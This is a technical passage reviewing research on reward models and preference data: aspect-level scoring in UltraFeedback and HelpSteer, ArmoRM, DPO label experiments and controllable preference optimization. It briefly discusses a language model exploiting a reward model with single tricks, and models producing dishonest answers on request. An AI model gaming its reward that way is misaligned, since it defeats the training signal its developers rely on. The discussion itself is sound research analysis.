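Four answers make six possible pairs, so the 63,967 UltraFeedback prompts could have produced 383,802. The missing 11% were probably ties.

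The loss is the usual one for reward models with a margin, m, added:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

The margin is the gap between the two answers' scores in the training data, rescaled to at most 1. It is 0 for datasets that record only which answer won. If UltraRM rates the chosen answer one point higher than the other, the loss is 0.31 without a margin and 0.69 with a margin of 1, so UltraRM has to separate clear wins more widely than narrow ones. The scores in the training data therefore determine both which answer is preferred and how large the margin is.

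Cui and colleagues trained three versions of a reward model. The main version used mean aspect scores for the UltraFeedback pairs, the second used overall scores instead, and the third used mean aspect scores and only UltraFeedback data. They tested all three on four sets of human preferences, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Test | Mean aspect score | Overall score | Mean aspect score, UltraFeedback only |
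|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 71.0 | 71.0 | 66.7 |
| OpenAI WebGPT | 65.2 | 62.0 | 65.1 |
| OpenAI Summarization | 74.0 | 73.0 | 66.8 |
| Stanford SHP | 73.7 | 73.6 | 68.4 |
| Average | 71.0 | 69.9 | 66.8 |

The mean aspect score led by 1.1 points on average. About three-quarters of that lead comes from WebGPT, a set of long answers to questions. Without WebGPT, the average lead is 0.4 points.

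WebGPT is also the only one of the four tests for which UltraRM had no matching training data. Adding human choices like those in the other three tests to UltraFeedback raised accuracy by 4.3 to 7.2 points on those tests, but by only 0.1 points on WebGPT. WebGPT is therefore the best test of what UltraRM learned from GPT-4. The choice of score mattered there, and with overall scores UltraRM fell slightly behind SteamSHP, an older open reward model that scored 62.6%.

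The WebGPT dataset has 19,578 pairs, so if Cui and colleagues tested on most of them, the random choice of test questions can't explain a gap of 3.2 points. Random variation in training might explain it, since they report only one result for each version. They also don't report a version trained on UltraFeedback's overall scores alone, which would have shown the difference more clearly than training on a mixture with 409,677 other pairs.

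UltraRM works as a reward model. On AlpacaEval, the chatbot UltraLM-13B won 76.5% of comparisons against an older OpenAI model when it gave one answer to each question, and 91.5% when UltraRM picked the best of 16 answers. But GPT-4 both judged those comparisons and rated the training data. And without the same test for the version trained on overall scores, the result is little evidence on whether rating by aspect helps.

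### What else could explain the gap

Cui and colleagues offer two explanations for the WebGPT result. Rating each aspect separately may produce more precise scores, or GPT-4 may have scored the aspects more consistently because it rated all four answers together. They recommend both practices for future datasets, but their experiment can't show whether both are needed.

Work with human raters gives some independent support for the second explanation. For *HelpSteer2*, a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, Wang, Dong and colleagues had each annotator rate two answers to the same prompt one after the other. They found that this gave better calibrated scores, since an annotator who thinks one answer is much better will make sure the scores reflect it.

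A developer could tell the explanations apart by showing GPT-4 all four answers and a detailed rubric, but asking for only one overall score per answer. If a reward model trained on those scores matched the main version of UltraRM, that would suggest that rating each aspect separately contributed little to UltraRM's performance.

The faulty overall scores are another possible cause. Cui and colleagues write that they used the ratings from the critique prompt directly, and they mention neither the fault nor a second run with corrected scores. The false 10s may therefore have been in the training data, but they don't report enough to confirm this.

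Even so, the fault probably explains only part of the gap. Argilla found about 2,000 suspect answers, and each can appear in at most three pairs, so they could affect at most 6,000 of the 340,025 UltraFeedback pairs, or 1.8%. The margin would have made these errors more harmful than ordinary ones, though, because a false 10 trains the reward model to score a bad answer far above a better one.

### Predicting each aspect separately

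UltraRM learns from the average of the four scores, so it can't report that an answer is helpful but false. A reward model can instead have one output per aspect and learn to predict the judge's scores directly. Its loss is the sum of the squared errors:

loss = (predicted score₁ − actual score₁)² + (predicted score₂ − actual score₂)² + …

If an answer has a 4 for helpfulness and a 2 for correctness, and the reward model predicts 3.5 and 3, the squared-error loss is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. This method, called regression, doesn't need pairs of answers, since each scored answer is a training example. It also keeps the meaning of the scale, so a developer can discard every answer with a predicted correctness below 3, whereas an ordinary reward model can only rank answers to the same prompt.

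In NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets, human annotators rate each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The original HelpSteer had one annotator per answer. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues used about 1,000 annotators, with at least three for each of its 21,362 answers, and discarded around half of the ratings they collected. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 in the first batches to 0.79 in the final data. Agreement on coherence reached only 0.43.

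The HelpSteer2 paper reports that Llama 3 70B scored 66.1% on RewardBench when trained on HelpSteer and 88.8% when trained on HelpSteer2. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs of answers covering ordinary chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning, and guessing would score 50%. The prompts and answers also differed between the datasets, so better ratings may not explain the whole gap. But both datasets use the same five aspects, so rating each aspect separately evidently does not make up for poor data.

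To rank answers, Wang and colleagues combined the five predictions with fixed weights. For their largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, the formula was:

reward = 0.30 × helpfulness + 0.74 × correctness + 0.46 × coherence + 0.47 × complexity − 0.33 × verbosity

With a negative weight on verbosity, a developer can counteract a reward model's preference for long answers.

Using only the helpfulness prediction lowered the RewardBench result by 1.0 point. The true benefit of including the other scores may be even smaller, because Wang and colleagues searched for the best weights to two decimal places, apparently on RewardBench itself. The other scores also contained little additional information. In HelpSteer2, for example, correctness and helpfulness have a correlation of 0.94.

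### Regression against pairs on the same answers

HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback differ in their prompts, answers and raters, so comparing reward models trained on each wouldn't show which kind of label is better. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) removed most of these differences. The annotators who rated the HelpSteer2 answers also compared the two answers to each prompt and marked the winner as slightly better, better or much better. After the researchers dropped pairs with no clear winner, 7,118 pairs remained.

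HelpSteer2-Preference trained Llama 3.1 70B on the ratings alone, on the comparisons alone, and on both. One version of the pairwise loss multiplied each pair's loss by the strength of the preference, so a "much better" pair counted three times as much as a "slightly better" one.

| Training | RewardBench (%) |
|---|---|
| Regression on all five aspects | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness alone | 93.0 |
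| Pairs, ordinary loss | 91.5 |
| Pairs, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness, then weighted pairs | 93.7 |

With about 3,000 test pairs, the margin of error is roughly one point, so most of these differences could be due to chance. Still, the four extra aspects did not help. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model trained on helpfulness alone doesn't have to balance conflicting goals. They conclude that the format of the labels matters less than whether training uses all the information in them, including how strong each preference is.

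This seems to contradict the earlier finding that using only helpfulness lowered the score by 1.0 point. In that earlier test, though, the reward model had apparently learned all five aspects, and the researchers ignored four of its outputs. Here they trained a separate model on helpfulness alone. The choice of weights could also explain a difference this small.

Combining ratings and comparisons may have worked best because comparisons capture details that ratings miss. Annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs where both answers had the same helpfulness score. A scale of five whole numbers is too coarse to record such preferences.

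In an early experiment, Wang and colleagues turned individual ratings into pairs by marking the higher-rated answer as the winner, and these pairs trained comparatively poor reward models. They think people apply different standards when they rate answers than when they compare them. This result is less encouraging for UltraFeedback, because most developers who use it make the same conversion. Rating the four answers side by side may have reduced the problem for the aspect scores.

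### ArmoRM and weights that depend on the prompt

ArmoRM, the reward model from *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, replaces fixed weights like NVIDIA's with weights that depend on the prompt.

Its developers froze an existing Llama 3 8B reward model that had been trained on ordinary preference pairs. They added a layer on top that predicts 19 scores drawn from eight datasets, including UltraFeedback's four aspects and its overall score. Even similar scores get separate outputs, such as helpfulness in UltraFeedback and helpfulness in HelpSteer, because GPT-4 rated the first and people rated the second, using different rubrics. No answer has all 19 ratings, so the loss skips the missing ones.

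Most of the predicted scores rose with an answer's verbosity. To correct for this, the developers subtracted a multiple of the predicted verbosity score, v, from each score:

adjusted scoreᵢ = scoreᵢ − λᵢ × v

Each λ was set so that the adjusted score had no correlation with verbosity across the UltraFeedback answers. This removes a bias towards length, but it may also remove some credit for real quality, since the extra length sometimes adds useful information.

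A small network, called the gate, then reads the prompt and produces 19 weights that are never negative and add up to 1. The final reward is the weighted sum:

reward = w₁(prompt) × adjusted score₁ + … + w₁₉(prompt) × adjusted score₁₉

Suppose there are only two scores, truthfulness and helpfulness, each from 0 to 1. Answer A gets 0.9 and 0.5, and answer B gets 0.6 and 0.9. For a question about drug doses, the gate might give truthfulness a weight of 0.8 and helpfulness 0.2. A then gets a weighted total of 0.82, and B gets 0.66. For a request for a poem, the gate might reverse the weights, so A gets 0.58 and B gets 0.84. The developers trained the gate on preference pairs.

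ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the reward model it was built on. (These scores include an extra group of older tests that NVIDIA leaves out. Without it, ArmoRM scores 90.8.)

| RewardBench category | Original reward model | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4 | 96.9 |
| Harder chat | 65.1 | 76.8 |
| Safety | 87.8 | 92.2 |
| Reasoning | 86.4 | 97.3 |

It is hard to know how much of this improvement comes from scoring aspects separately. ArmoRM was trained on over half a million additional ratings, and its gate was trained on about a million pairs, including 80,000 about mathematical reasoning and others about safety. The developers don't report results for an ordinary reward model trained on the same data, or for a version of ArmoRM with fixed weights. They also froze the original model, so all 19 scores come from features it had already learned, mostly from plain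 pairs.

Scores in the harder chat category may also be inflated for models trained on GPT-4's judgements. Wang and colleagues point out that GPT-4 supplied some of the correct answers in that category. Their best reward model matched a competitor on the parts people labelled, but trailed it by 11 to 19 points on the parts GPT-4 labelled. They suspect that the competitor was trained on GPT-4's judgements, as ArmoRM was.

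ArmoRM's separate outputs are useful to researchers even if they don't improve its accuracy. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) used them to train a small Llama model on mixtures of two qualities and then measure its performance on three others not used in training. *reward-lens* (2026), a set of tools for looking inside reward models, compared ArmoRM with a single-output model from the Chinese company Skywork. In the Skywork model, a preference formed about 90% of the way through the network, whatever quality separated the two answers. In ArmoRM, the preference formed earlier on average, at a point that varied much more from pair to pair, which fits a design with several scores and changing weights.

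### Learning from aspects and pairs together

A developer can train one reward model on both aspect scores and preference pairs. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to output a single reward, learned from pairs, and a set of aspect scores, learned by regression. They added the two losses together, so both kinds of label train the same network.

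In one experiment, researchers trained Google's Gemma 2B on UltraFeedback's aspect scores and 400,000 pairs from the Unified-Feedback collection, then tested it on RewardBench.

| Training data | Output used for ranking | RewardBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Aspect scores only | mean of the aspect scores | 50.6 |
| Pairs only | single reward | 68.2 |
| Both | mean of the aspect scores | 63.6 |
| Both | single reward | 72.8 |

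The reward model did no better than guessing when trained on aspect scores alone. This seems partly due to its small base model, since Mistral 7B reached 76.3% with the same aspect scores and 80.7% when it also learned from pairs. These results don't fairly compare the two kinds of label, because the pairs and the aspect scores came from different datasets.

Training on aspect scores as well as preference pairs raised the single reward's accuracy by 4.6 points, although the model trained on both also had more data. Other methods achieved much of that gain without aspect scores. Combining three reward models reached 71.0%, and continuing to train the reward model to write text while it learned to score answers reached 71.5%.

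Aspect scores may make a reward model harder to exploit. Zhang and colleagues reason that a language model can raise one score with a single trick, but has more trouble raising several at once without writing a better answer. To test this, they used the human ratings from HelpSteer2 and picked the answer each reward model scored highest out of up to 405 candidates. They then checked the chosen answers with a larger reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. When the prompts came from a different source than the training data, the answers chosen by the jointly trained model kept improving as the number of candidates grew, while those chosen by some competing reward models got worse.

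Averaging a pair-trained model with a separate aspect-trained model also produced steady but smaller improvements. In the best-of-n test, that combination did worse than the pair-trained model alone, which the researchers attribute to the weakness of the aspect-trained model. The jointly trained model beat both, and did about as well when the researchers ignored its aspect scores and used only the single reward. The aspect scores seem to have helped by improving what the network learned, so a developer could use them in training and discard them afterwards.

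### Using aspects to write the worse answer

In all these methods, a judge or a person scores answers that already exist. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *RMBoost*, used aspects earlier, when a model writes the answers. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model writes one answer to the prompt.
2. The researchers decide whether the second answer should be better or worse.
3. The model rewrites the first answer to be better or worse on named aspects, such as accuracy or coverage.
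4. A judge can check the finished pair and remove it if the label seems wrong.

Given a summary of a forum post, for example, the model might write a worse version that leaves out a key event and changes a date. The original summary is the chosen answer and the worse version is the rejected one. Because these labels are decided before the worse version is written, nobody has to weigh a more accurate summary against a more complete one. The method depends on the model following the instruction to make an answer better or worse, which Shen and colleagues argue is easier than judging two finished answers on several qualities at once.

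To test whether the aspects mattered, the researchers replaced their definitions with general words such as "good" and "bad". They trained Gemini Nano-1, a small Google model, on a mix of original preference pairs and the new synthetic ones, and measured how often it picked the preferred answer.

| Test | Original pairs only | With synthetic pairs, no aspects | With synthetic pairs and aspects |
|---|---|---|---|
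| Answers based on Wikipedia | 63.67 | 63.67 | 67.97 |
| UltraFeedback | 79.69 | 88.28 | 90.23 |
| Summaries | 74.61 | 75.78 | 77.34 |

On the Wikipedia questions, the synthetic pairs helped only when the instructions named aspects. On UltraFeedback, most of the gain came without them.

These figures are weaker evidence than they appear. Every accuracy in the table is a whole multiple of 1/256, which suggests that each test used only 256 pairs. In that case, naming the aspects changed the results by 11, 5 and 4 pairs, and chance could produce differences of that size. All three differences are in the same direction, which is some evidence of a real effect. Shen and colleagues also tested UltraFeedback only on pairs whose overall scores differed by at least 1.5 points, so the 90% accuracy is for fairly easy cases.

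If the effect is real, it supports naming aspects when writing answers. It doesn't show that a judge should score them separately.

### Results on RewardBench 2

By late 2024, the best reward models scored above 90% on the original RewardBench, which left little room to tell them apart. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test with 1,865 prompts, mostly from real users, and usually four answers to each. Models typically score about 20 points lower on it than on the original.

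Skywork-Reward-V2, with 8 billion parameters, had the highest score in Malik and colleagues' 2025 results, at 84.1%. They don't group the models by whether they learned from aspects, so the ranking doesn't allow a clean comparison between those that did and those that didn't. Their list of the top 21 models, which goes down to a score of 72.5%, doesn't include ArmoRM or NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 models. It does include two reward models that Malik and colleagues trained on plain pairs with the ordinary loss. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 76.1% and the 8-billion one 72.8%, so a reward model can do well without separate outputs for each aspect.

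The pairs can still be based partly on aspect scores. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on two datasets: the Tülu 3 pairs, which GPT-4o labelled with a method derived from UltraFeedback's, and a Skywork collection of about 80,000 pairs from existing datasets. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| RewardBench 2 category | Tülu 3 pairs | Skywork pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 75.4 | 62.5 |
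| Precise instructions | 45.0 | 38.1 |
| Maths | 63.9 | 66.7 |
| Safety | 86.7 | 92.0 |
| Staying on topic | 76.2 | 92.3 |
| Questions with several right answers | 69.1 | 71.1 |
| Average | 69.4 | 70.5 |

The Tülu 3 pairs were better for factual accuracy with all five base models that Malik and colleagues tried, by 8.5 to 12.9 points, as one would hope, since the labels give truthfulness and honesty half the weight. They were better for precise instructions only with Llama, even though instruction following is one of the four aspects.

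The aspects may not have caused the factual advantage. The Tülu 3 dataset is more than three times as large and has different prompts and answers. GPT-4o also helped decide which answers count as accurate in RewardBench 2, so a reward model trained on GPT-4o's judgements may have learned the same mistakes.

A reward model that scores higher on these tests doesn't always produce a better chatbot. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to go with worse language models after training. Across 113 reward models, RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with results when the reward model was used for best-of-n sampling. The relationship was much weaker when it was used for PPO.

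Malik and colleagues used each of 17 reward models to train the same language model with PPO. Before this training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks. Nine of the reward models came from the same model family as the language model and had trained on similar prompts. Their RewardBench 2 scores ranged from about 50 to 69, yet all nine raised the language model's average to between 59.5 and 60.7. Three reward models built on a different version of Llama scored higher, from 69 to 73, but raised the average only to between 54.5 and 56.4. A lead of about one point, like the one UltraRM gained from aspect scores, may therefore make no visible difference once a developer uses the reward model to train a language model.

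## Evidence from models trained on the preferences

The most direct test of UltraFeedback's two kinds of score is to train a language model on each. Ivison and colleagues did this with DPO, and the model trained on mean aspect scores averaged 0.7 points higher, but they report only one run of each. Later studies found that DPO works well with much cruder labels, so aspect scores can do little to raise a model's average. They are more clearly useful when training keeps them separate, because one model can then learn several trade-offs between aspects.

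### Two sets of labels for the same prompts

Ivison and colleagues started from TÜLU 2 13B, a version of Llama 2 already fine-tuned on example answers. They made two sets of preference pairs from the same 60,908 UltraFeedback prompts. One set used the overall score to pick the chosen and rejected answers, and the other used the mean aspect score. They then ran DPO on each set, tested the models on 11 benchmarks in six categories, and averaged the results with equal weight for each category.

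| Category | SFT model | Overall score | Mean aspect score | Difference between the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 55.4 | 55.6 | 55.3 | −0.3 |
| Reasoning | 47.8 | 48.8 | 50.9 | +2.1 |
| Coding | 45.1 | 46.5 | 45.9 | −0.6 |
| Truthfulness | 56.6 | 67.6 | 69.3 | +1.7 |
| Safety | 91.8 | 92.1 | 91.9 | −0.2 |
| Instruction following | 44.2 | 51.1 | 52.8 | +1.7 |
| Average | 56.8 | 60.3 | 61.0 | +0.7 |

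The mean aspect score did better in truthfulness, instruction following and reasoning, and slightly worse in the other three categories. The gains in truthfulness and instruction following make sense because both are among the four aspects GPT-4 scored. The largest gain was in reasoning, which GPT-4 did not score as an aspect.

Without repeated runs, it is hard to tell how much of the 0.7-point lead is luck. The same paper gives a PPO model trained with the same setup an average of 62.2 in one table and 61.7 in another, with no explanation. If a repeat can shift the average by half a point, a lead of 0.7 is weak evidence. The individual categories are noisier. Truthfulness is measured by a single benchmark of about 800 questions, so each model's score has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

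The truthfulness result avoids one problem with earlier tests. Ivison and colleagues used a version of the data without the TruthfulQA prompts, so neither model had trained on the test questions. In a side experiment, training on only the 811 TruthfulQA prompts lowered the truthfulness score slightly, from 56.6 to 55.7. Training on 2,339 FalseQA prompts raised it to 60.8. These results make contamination look like a smaller worry than it first seems, though a few hundred pairs may be too few to teach a model the answers.

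The instruction-following gain is harder to interpret. Two of the three instruction-following benchmarks are versions of AlpacaEval, where a GPT-4 model judges the answers, so a model can improve its score by matching GPT-4's preferences more closely. When Ivison and colleagues let PPO models move further from the SFT model to increase reward, AlpacaEval 2 scores kept rising while scores on school maths fell.

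The comparison also has the same confounds as the one with UltraRM, so even a real gain of 0.7 points might not come from the split into aspects. Ivison and colleagues describe their version of the data as manually cleaned, but they don't say whether the cleaning removed the false 10s from the overall scores.

Most of the benefit of training on UltraFeedback didn't depend on the choice of score. With DPO, training on overall scores raised the average by 3.5 points, and training on mean aspect scores raised it by 4.2. Switching from DPO to PPO on the mean aspect data added another 1.2 points, more than the 0.7-point difference between the two scores. The researchers didn't run PPO with the overall scores, so they compared the two scores only under DPO.

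### The broader claim about aspect ratings

Ivison and colleagues tested 14 datasets and concluded more generally that data with a separate rating for each aspect tends to work better than data with only overall judgements. Besides UltraFeedback, their evidence is HelpSteer, for which they averaged the human ratings of every quality except verbosity. Training on its 9,270 pairs produced an average score of 58.0, about the same as the 58.1 from HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons from Anthropic with 17 times as many pairs (158,530).

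These two datasets have different prompts, answers and annotators, and any of these could explain why the smaller one did so well. The HelpSteer model scored 2.9 points higher on coding and 2.2 higher on reasoning, while the HH-RLHF model scored 5.3 points higher on truthfulness. Their nearly equal averages are partly a coincidence of which benchmarks were included.

The difference in size is also less impressive than it looks. When Ivison and colleagues cut HH-RLHF to 60,908 pairs, the average score of the model trained on it fell only from 58.1 to 57.8. Removing more than half the pairs made a difference of only 0.3 points, so a smaller dataset can match HH-RLHF without having better labels.

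Other results from the same tests count against the broader claim. Nectar, a synthetic dataset without aspect ratings, reached 59.2, better than HelpSteer. UltraFeedback with overall scores reached 60.3, better than every dataset except the other version of UltraFeedback, so something about its prompts, answers or judge made it unusually good even without the aspect scores.

Ivison and colleagues also suggest that aspect ratings matter more than the strength of the models that wrote the answers. To test this, they sorted UltraFeedback's 17 models into three groups by mean aspect score and trained on 10,000 pairs from each group. The average score was 57.3 with answers from the strongest models, 58.1 with those from the middle group, and 57.5 with those from the weakest. This is good evidence that the answering models' strength made little difference. But all three sets used mean aspect scores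 as labels, so the experiment can't show what the aspects contributed.

HelpSteer did less well in a later comparison by Djuhera and colleagues, who trained a Llama model and a Qwen model on five preference datasets. The one from the HelpSteer series came fourth with Llama and last with Qwen. In many of its pairs, an independent reward model gave the two answers similar scores, which the researchers think makes for a weak training signal. The best of the five was the Tülu 3 data, whose labels come from a method based on UltraFeedback's. Both the best dataset and one of the worst therefore used aspect ratings, which evidently can't make up for answers that are too alike.

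### Labels from model size alone

If aspect scores make labels more accurate, much cruder labels should produce clearly worse models. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* with pairs labelled by model size, like DeltaQwen's. They had two Qwen 2.5 models answer each of the 271,000 prompts behind the Tülu 3 preference data, and always labelled the 3-billion-parameter model's answer as chosen and the 1.5-billion-parameter model's as rejected. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 SFT model on these pairs with DPO and tested it on 11 benchmarks.

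| Training data | Average | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| none (the SFT model) | 57.2 | 46.8 |
| Tülu 3 data: answers from strong models, labels from GPT-4o | 63.0 | 56.1 |
| small Qwen models, labels from model size | 63.4 | 57.7 |
| small Qwen models, labels from GPT-4o | 62.9 | 62.4 |

The pairs labelled by size did as well as the Tülu 3 data, for which the GPT-4o judgements alone cost about $10,000. But these two datasets contain different answers. The last two rows are a better test of the labels because they use the same answers, labelled by size in one row and by GPT-4o with the Tülu 3 method in the other. GPT-4o agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of pairs, so switching to its labels changed about one in five, yet the average fell by half a point.

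The exception is TruthfulQA, where GPT-4o's labels produced a score 4.7 points higher, a gap that is hard to attribute to the choice of questions. A size rule prefers the larger model's answer even when it repeats a misconception that the smaller model avoids, while a judge that scores truthfulness and honesty can catch the error. This is the result one would hope for from aspect scores, but it doesn't show that scoring the aspects separately was necessary. GPT-4o might have caught the same false answers if asked for one overall score, which Geng and colleagues didn't test.

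#### Why crude labels can work

Geng and colleagues argue that DPO learns from the difference between two answers, so neither answer has to be good. They first noticed this with UltraFeedback. They removed every answer from models at least about as strong as Llama 3.2 3B, then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the rest. Fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone cut the model's average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, since it was imitating weaker models. DPO on the same chosen answers, paired with their rejected ones, raised the average slightly, from 63.9 to 64.5.

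A simpler experiment shows the mechanism more clearly. Before training, Llama 3.2 3B wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. The researchers built pairs in which the chosen answer had three headings and the rejected one had two. Fine-tuning on the three-heading answers reduced the average to 4.4. DPO on the pairs raised it to 81.1, with almost every word turned into a heading. The model had learned to add headings, far beyond the number in any training answer. DPO barely changed the average when both answers had three headings, and lowered it to 1.1 when the two-heading answer was the chosen one.

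They also prove a version of this for a much simpler kind of model, logistic regression, which sorts inputs into two classes. One teacher labels each input, a worse teacher labels it again, and a student learns to prefer the better teacher's labels. Let a be the cosine similarity between a model's parameters and those of a perfect model, so that 1 means perfect and 0 means no better than chance. The useful part of the training signal is:

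signal = (a of the better teacher − a of the worse teacher) × (1 − a² of the student)

If the student is at 0.8 and the teachers are at 0.5 and 0.3, the signal is 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072, which is positive even though both teachers are worse than the student. The teachers' mistakes add noise, but in a model with many parameters they rarely line up with the student's mistakes, so they do little harm if training stops early enough.

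Language models are far more complicated, but the proof suggests why scattered labelling errors might matter so little. Consistent errors could matter more, because DPO could exaggerate a judge's preference for longer answers, as it did with the headings.

#### How large the difference has to be

Geng and colleagues also made 21 datasets, one for each possible pair of seven Qwen 2.5 models ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They always marked the larger model's answer as chosen. GPT-4o scored a sample of answers from each model from 1 to 5. Results after DPO improved as the average gap between the two models' scores grew to about 0.55 points. Beyond that, nearly all the datasets, including the Tülu 3 data, worked equally well.

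UltraFeedback probably exceeds that threshold with either kind of score. Its answering models range from Falcon-40B, with a mean aspect score of 2.57, to GPT-4, with 4.50. If both scores produce a large enough gap, switching between them should change the average result very little, which fits the 0.7-point difference in the test with TÜLU 2.

A positive gap did not always improve the model. Pairing the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32-billion or 14-billion one left the trained model worse than the SFT model. DPO lowered the probability of both answers in these pairs. Since both were much better than what the SFT model could write, the researchers suspect that the model was unlearning good behaviour.

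### When the chosen answer matters

In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) reached the seemingly conflicting conclusion that the quality of the chosen answer matters most and the size of the gap is secondary. They trained the same Tülu 3 SFT model on 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, each with five answers that a reward model had ranked. Each result is the average of three runs.

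| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | AlpacaEval 2 | TruthfulQA | Precise instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (the SFT model) | none | 12.7 | 46.8 | 74.3 |
| low | worst | 25.8 | 56.1 | 76.5 |
| medium | worst | 26.7 | 58.0 | 75.8 |
| high | worst | 30.9 | 61.3 | 77.0 |
| best | worst | 36.5 | 62.2 | 77.4 |
| best | high | 33.6 | 58.7 | 76.0 |

Improving the chosen answer from low to best quality raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 10.7 points, while lowering the rejected answer from high to worst raised it by only 2.9. A better chosen answer also widens the quality gap between the two answers, so the researchers ran a second experiment to separate the effect of the chosen answer's quality from that of the gap. When they improved both answers and held the gap roughly constant, the score rose by 7.1 to 8.7 points. When they kept the chosen answers the same and widened the gap,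 it rose by 0.8 to 1.4 points.

Both studies may be right. Geng and colleagues found that improving the chosen answers helps until they match the quality of the model being trained, after which the benefit levels off. In Pan and colleagues' second experiment, all the answers came from UltraFeedback's original pool of 2023 models. Many of these models were probably weaker than the Tülu 3 SFT model, so the quality of the chosen answer could still matter.

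Pan and colleagues also derive the distribution of answers that DPO would reach if it minimised its loss perfectly. If the chosen and rejected answers to a prompt are drawn independently, it is:

p(answer) ∝ p₀(answer) × [share among chosen answers / share among rejected answers]^(1/β)

Suppose hedged answers make up 10% of the chosen answers to a prompt and 5% of the rejected ones. The ratio is 2, so with β = 1, a hedged answer becomes twice as likely relative to an answer equally common in both groups. With β = 0.1, the value used in these experiments, the factor is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Real training stops well short of that factor, but the formula helps explain how a difference of one heading could grow to 81.

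Using aspect scores instead of overall scores changes the chosen answer for about half of UltraFeedback's prompts. If the quality of the chosen answer matters as much as Pan and colleagues found, and one score were much better for selecting good answers, the test with TÜLU 2 should have shown a larger gap. The top answers under the two scores were probably about equally good in most cases, as with Notus and Zephyr.

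#### A reward model against a judge

To justify ranking answers with a reward model instead of a judge, Pan and colleagues took 10,000 prompts from the Tülu 3 version of UltraFeedback on which the reward model and the judge disagreed about the answers. They ran DPO separately on each one's choices, and the reward model's choices produced the better model. This suggests that a single number from a good reward model can be more useful than a judge's verdict, but they don't name the judge or give any scores, so the advantage could be large or trivial.

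Djuhera and colleagues provide better evidence that checking the preferences with a second model helps. They scored both answers in every UltraFeedback pair with a reward model and removed the pairs in which the rejected answer scored higher. They then repeated DPO with the same settings and tested the models on 14 benchmarks.

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| none (the SFT model) | 50.09 | 56.55 |
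| all UltraFeedback pairs | 51.39 | 58.39 |
| UltraFeedback without the disputed pairs | 52.85 | 59.04 |

With Llama, removing the disputed pairs more than doubled the benefit of training, from 1.3 points to 2.8. More than half of that improvement came from two benchmarks, TruthfulQA (up 4.5 points) and the coding test HumanEval (up 6.7). HumanEval has only 164 problems, so 6.7 points is about 11 problems. The result is more convincing because the same filter raised the average score for all five datasets with both models.

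The filter may work because it removes wrong labels, near-ties, or both. Either way, it adds a rater that is unlikely to share all of GPT-4's errors. A developer who can afford one more rating per answer might therefore gain more by adding a second rater than by adding another aspect.

Agreement between raters isn't enough to build a good dataset. When Djuhera and colleagues combined all five datasets using only this filter, the Llama model trained on the result scored 51.7, compared with 54.0 for the unfiltered Tülu 3 data. Its score on a difficult maths benchmark fell from 22.7 to 13.8. Training on UltraMix, their final mixture, raised the first score to 56.0.

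### Training that keeps the aspects separate

In all these experiments, each pair has one fixed winner. A developer can instead let the winner depend on what the user asks for, which requires a separate score for each aspect. Guo and colleagues (2024) do this in *Controllable Preference Optimization*, a method that puts target scores, such as 5 for honesty, in the prompt.

Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from example answers, with each prompt stating the scores that its answer received. This teaches the model what an answer with a given honesty score looks like. The second stage is a version of DPO in which the better answer is the one with the higher value:

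value = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + …

Here w is the weight of each aspect. If the prompt sets no target for an aspect, g is the answer's score. If it does, g is −λ × |score − target|, a penalty that grows with the distance from the target, and λ controls how severe the penalty is.

In the earlier comparison of ways to combine scores, answer A had 3 for honesty and 5 for helpfulness, and answer B had 5 for honesty and 3 for helpfulness. We can reuse these answers with both weights set to 1 and λ set to 2, leaving the other aspects aside.

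| Target in the prompt | Value of A | Value of B | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 + 5 = 8 | 5 + 3 = 8 | tie |
| honesty 5 | −4 + 5 = 1 | 0 + 3 = 3 | B |
| helpfulness 5 | 3 + 0 = 3 | 5 − 4 = 1 | A |

A plain average of these two scores would also tie the two answers at 4 each. With targets, the model learns from the same pair which answer to prefer when honesty matters most and which to prefer when helpfulness does.

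Guo and colleagues applied the method to helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, adding safety data because UltraFeedback has no harmlessness score. They report that the trained models follow the targets and achieve better trade-offs between the three qualities than models trained in the usual way. With this method, a developer can change the balance by editing the prompt, whereas Wu and colleagues had to train a new model for every set of weights.

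A model that has learned what answers rated 1 for honesty look like can produce them on request, so a developer would need to restrict which targets users can set. ArmoRM's prompt-dependent weights avoid this problem but give users no direct control.

#### Learning the balance from a few choices

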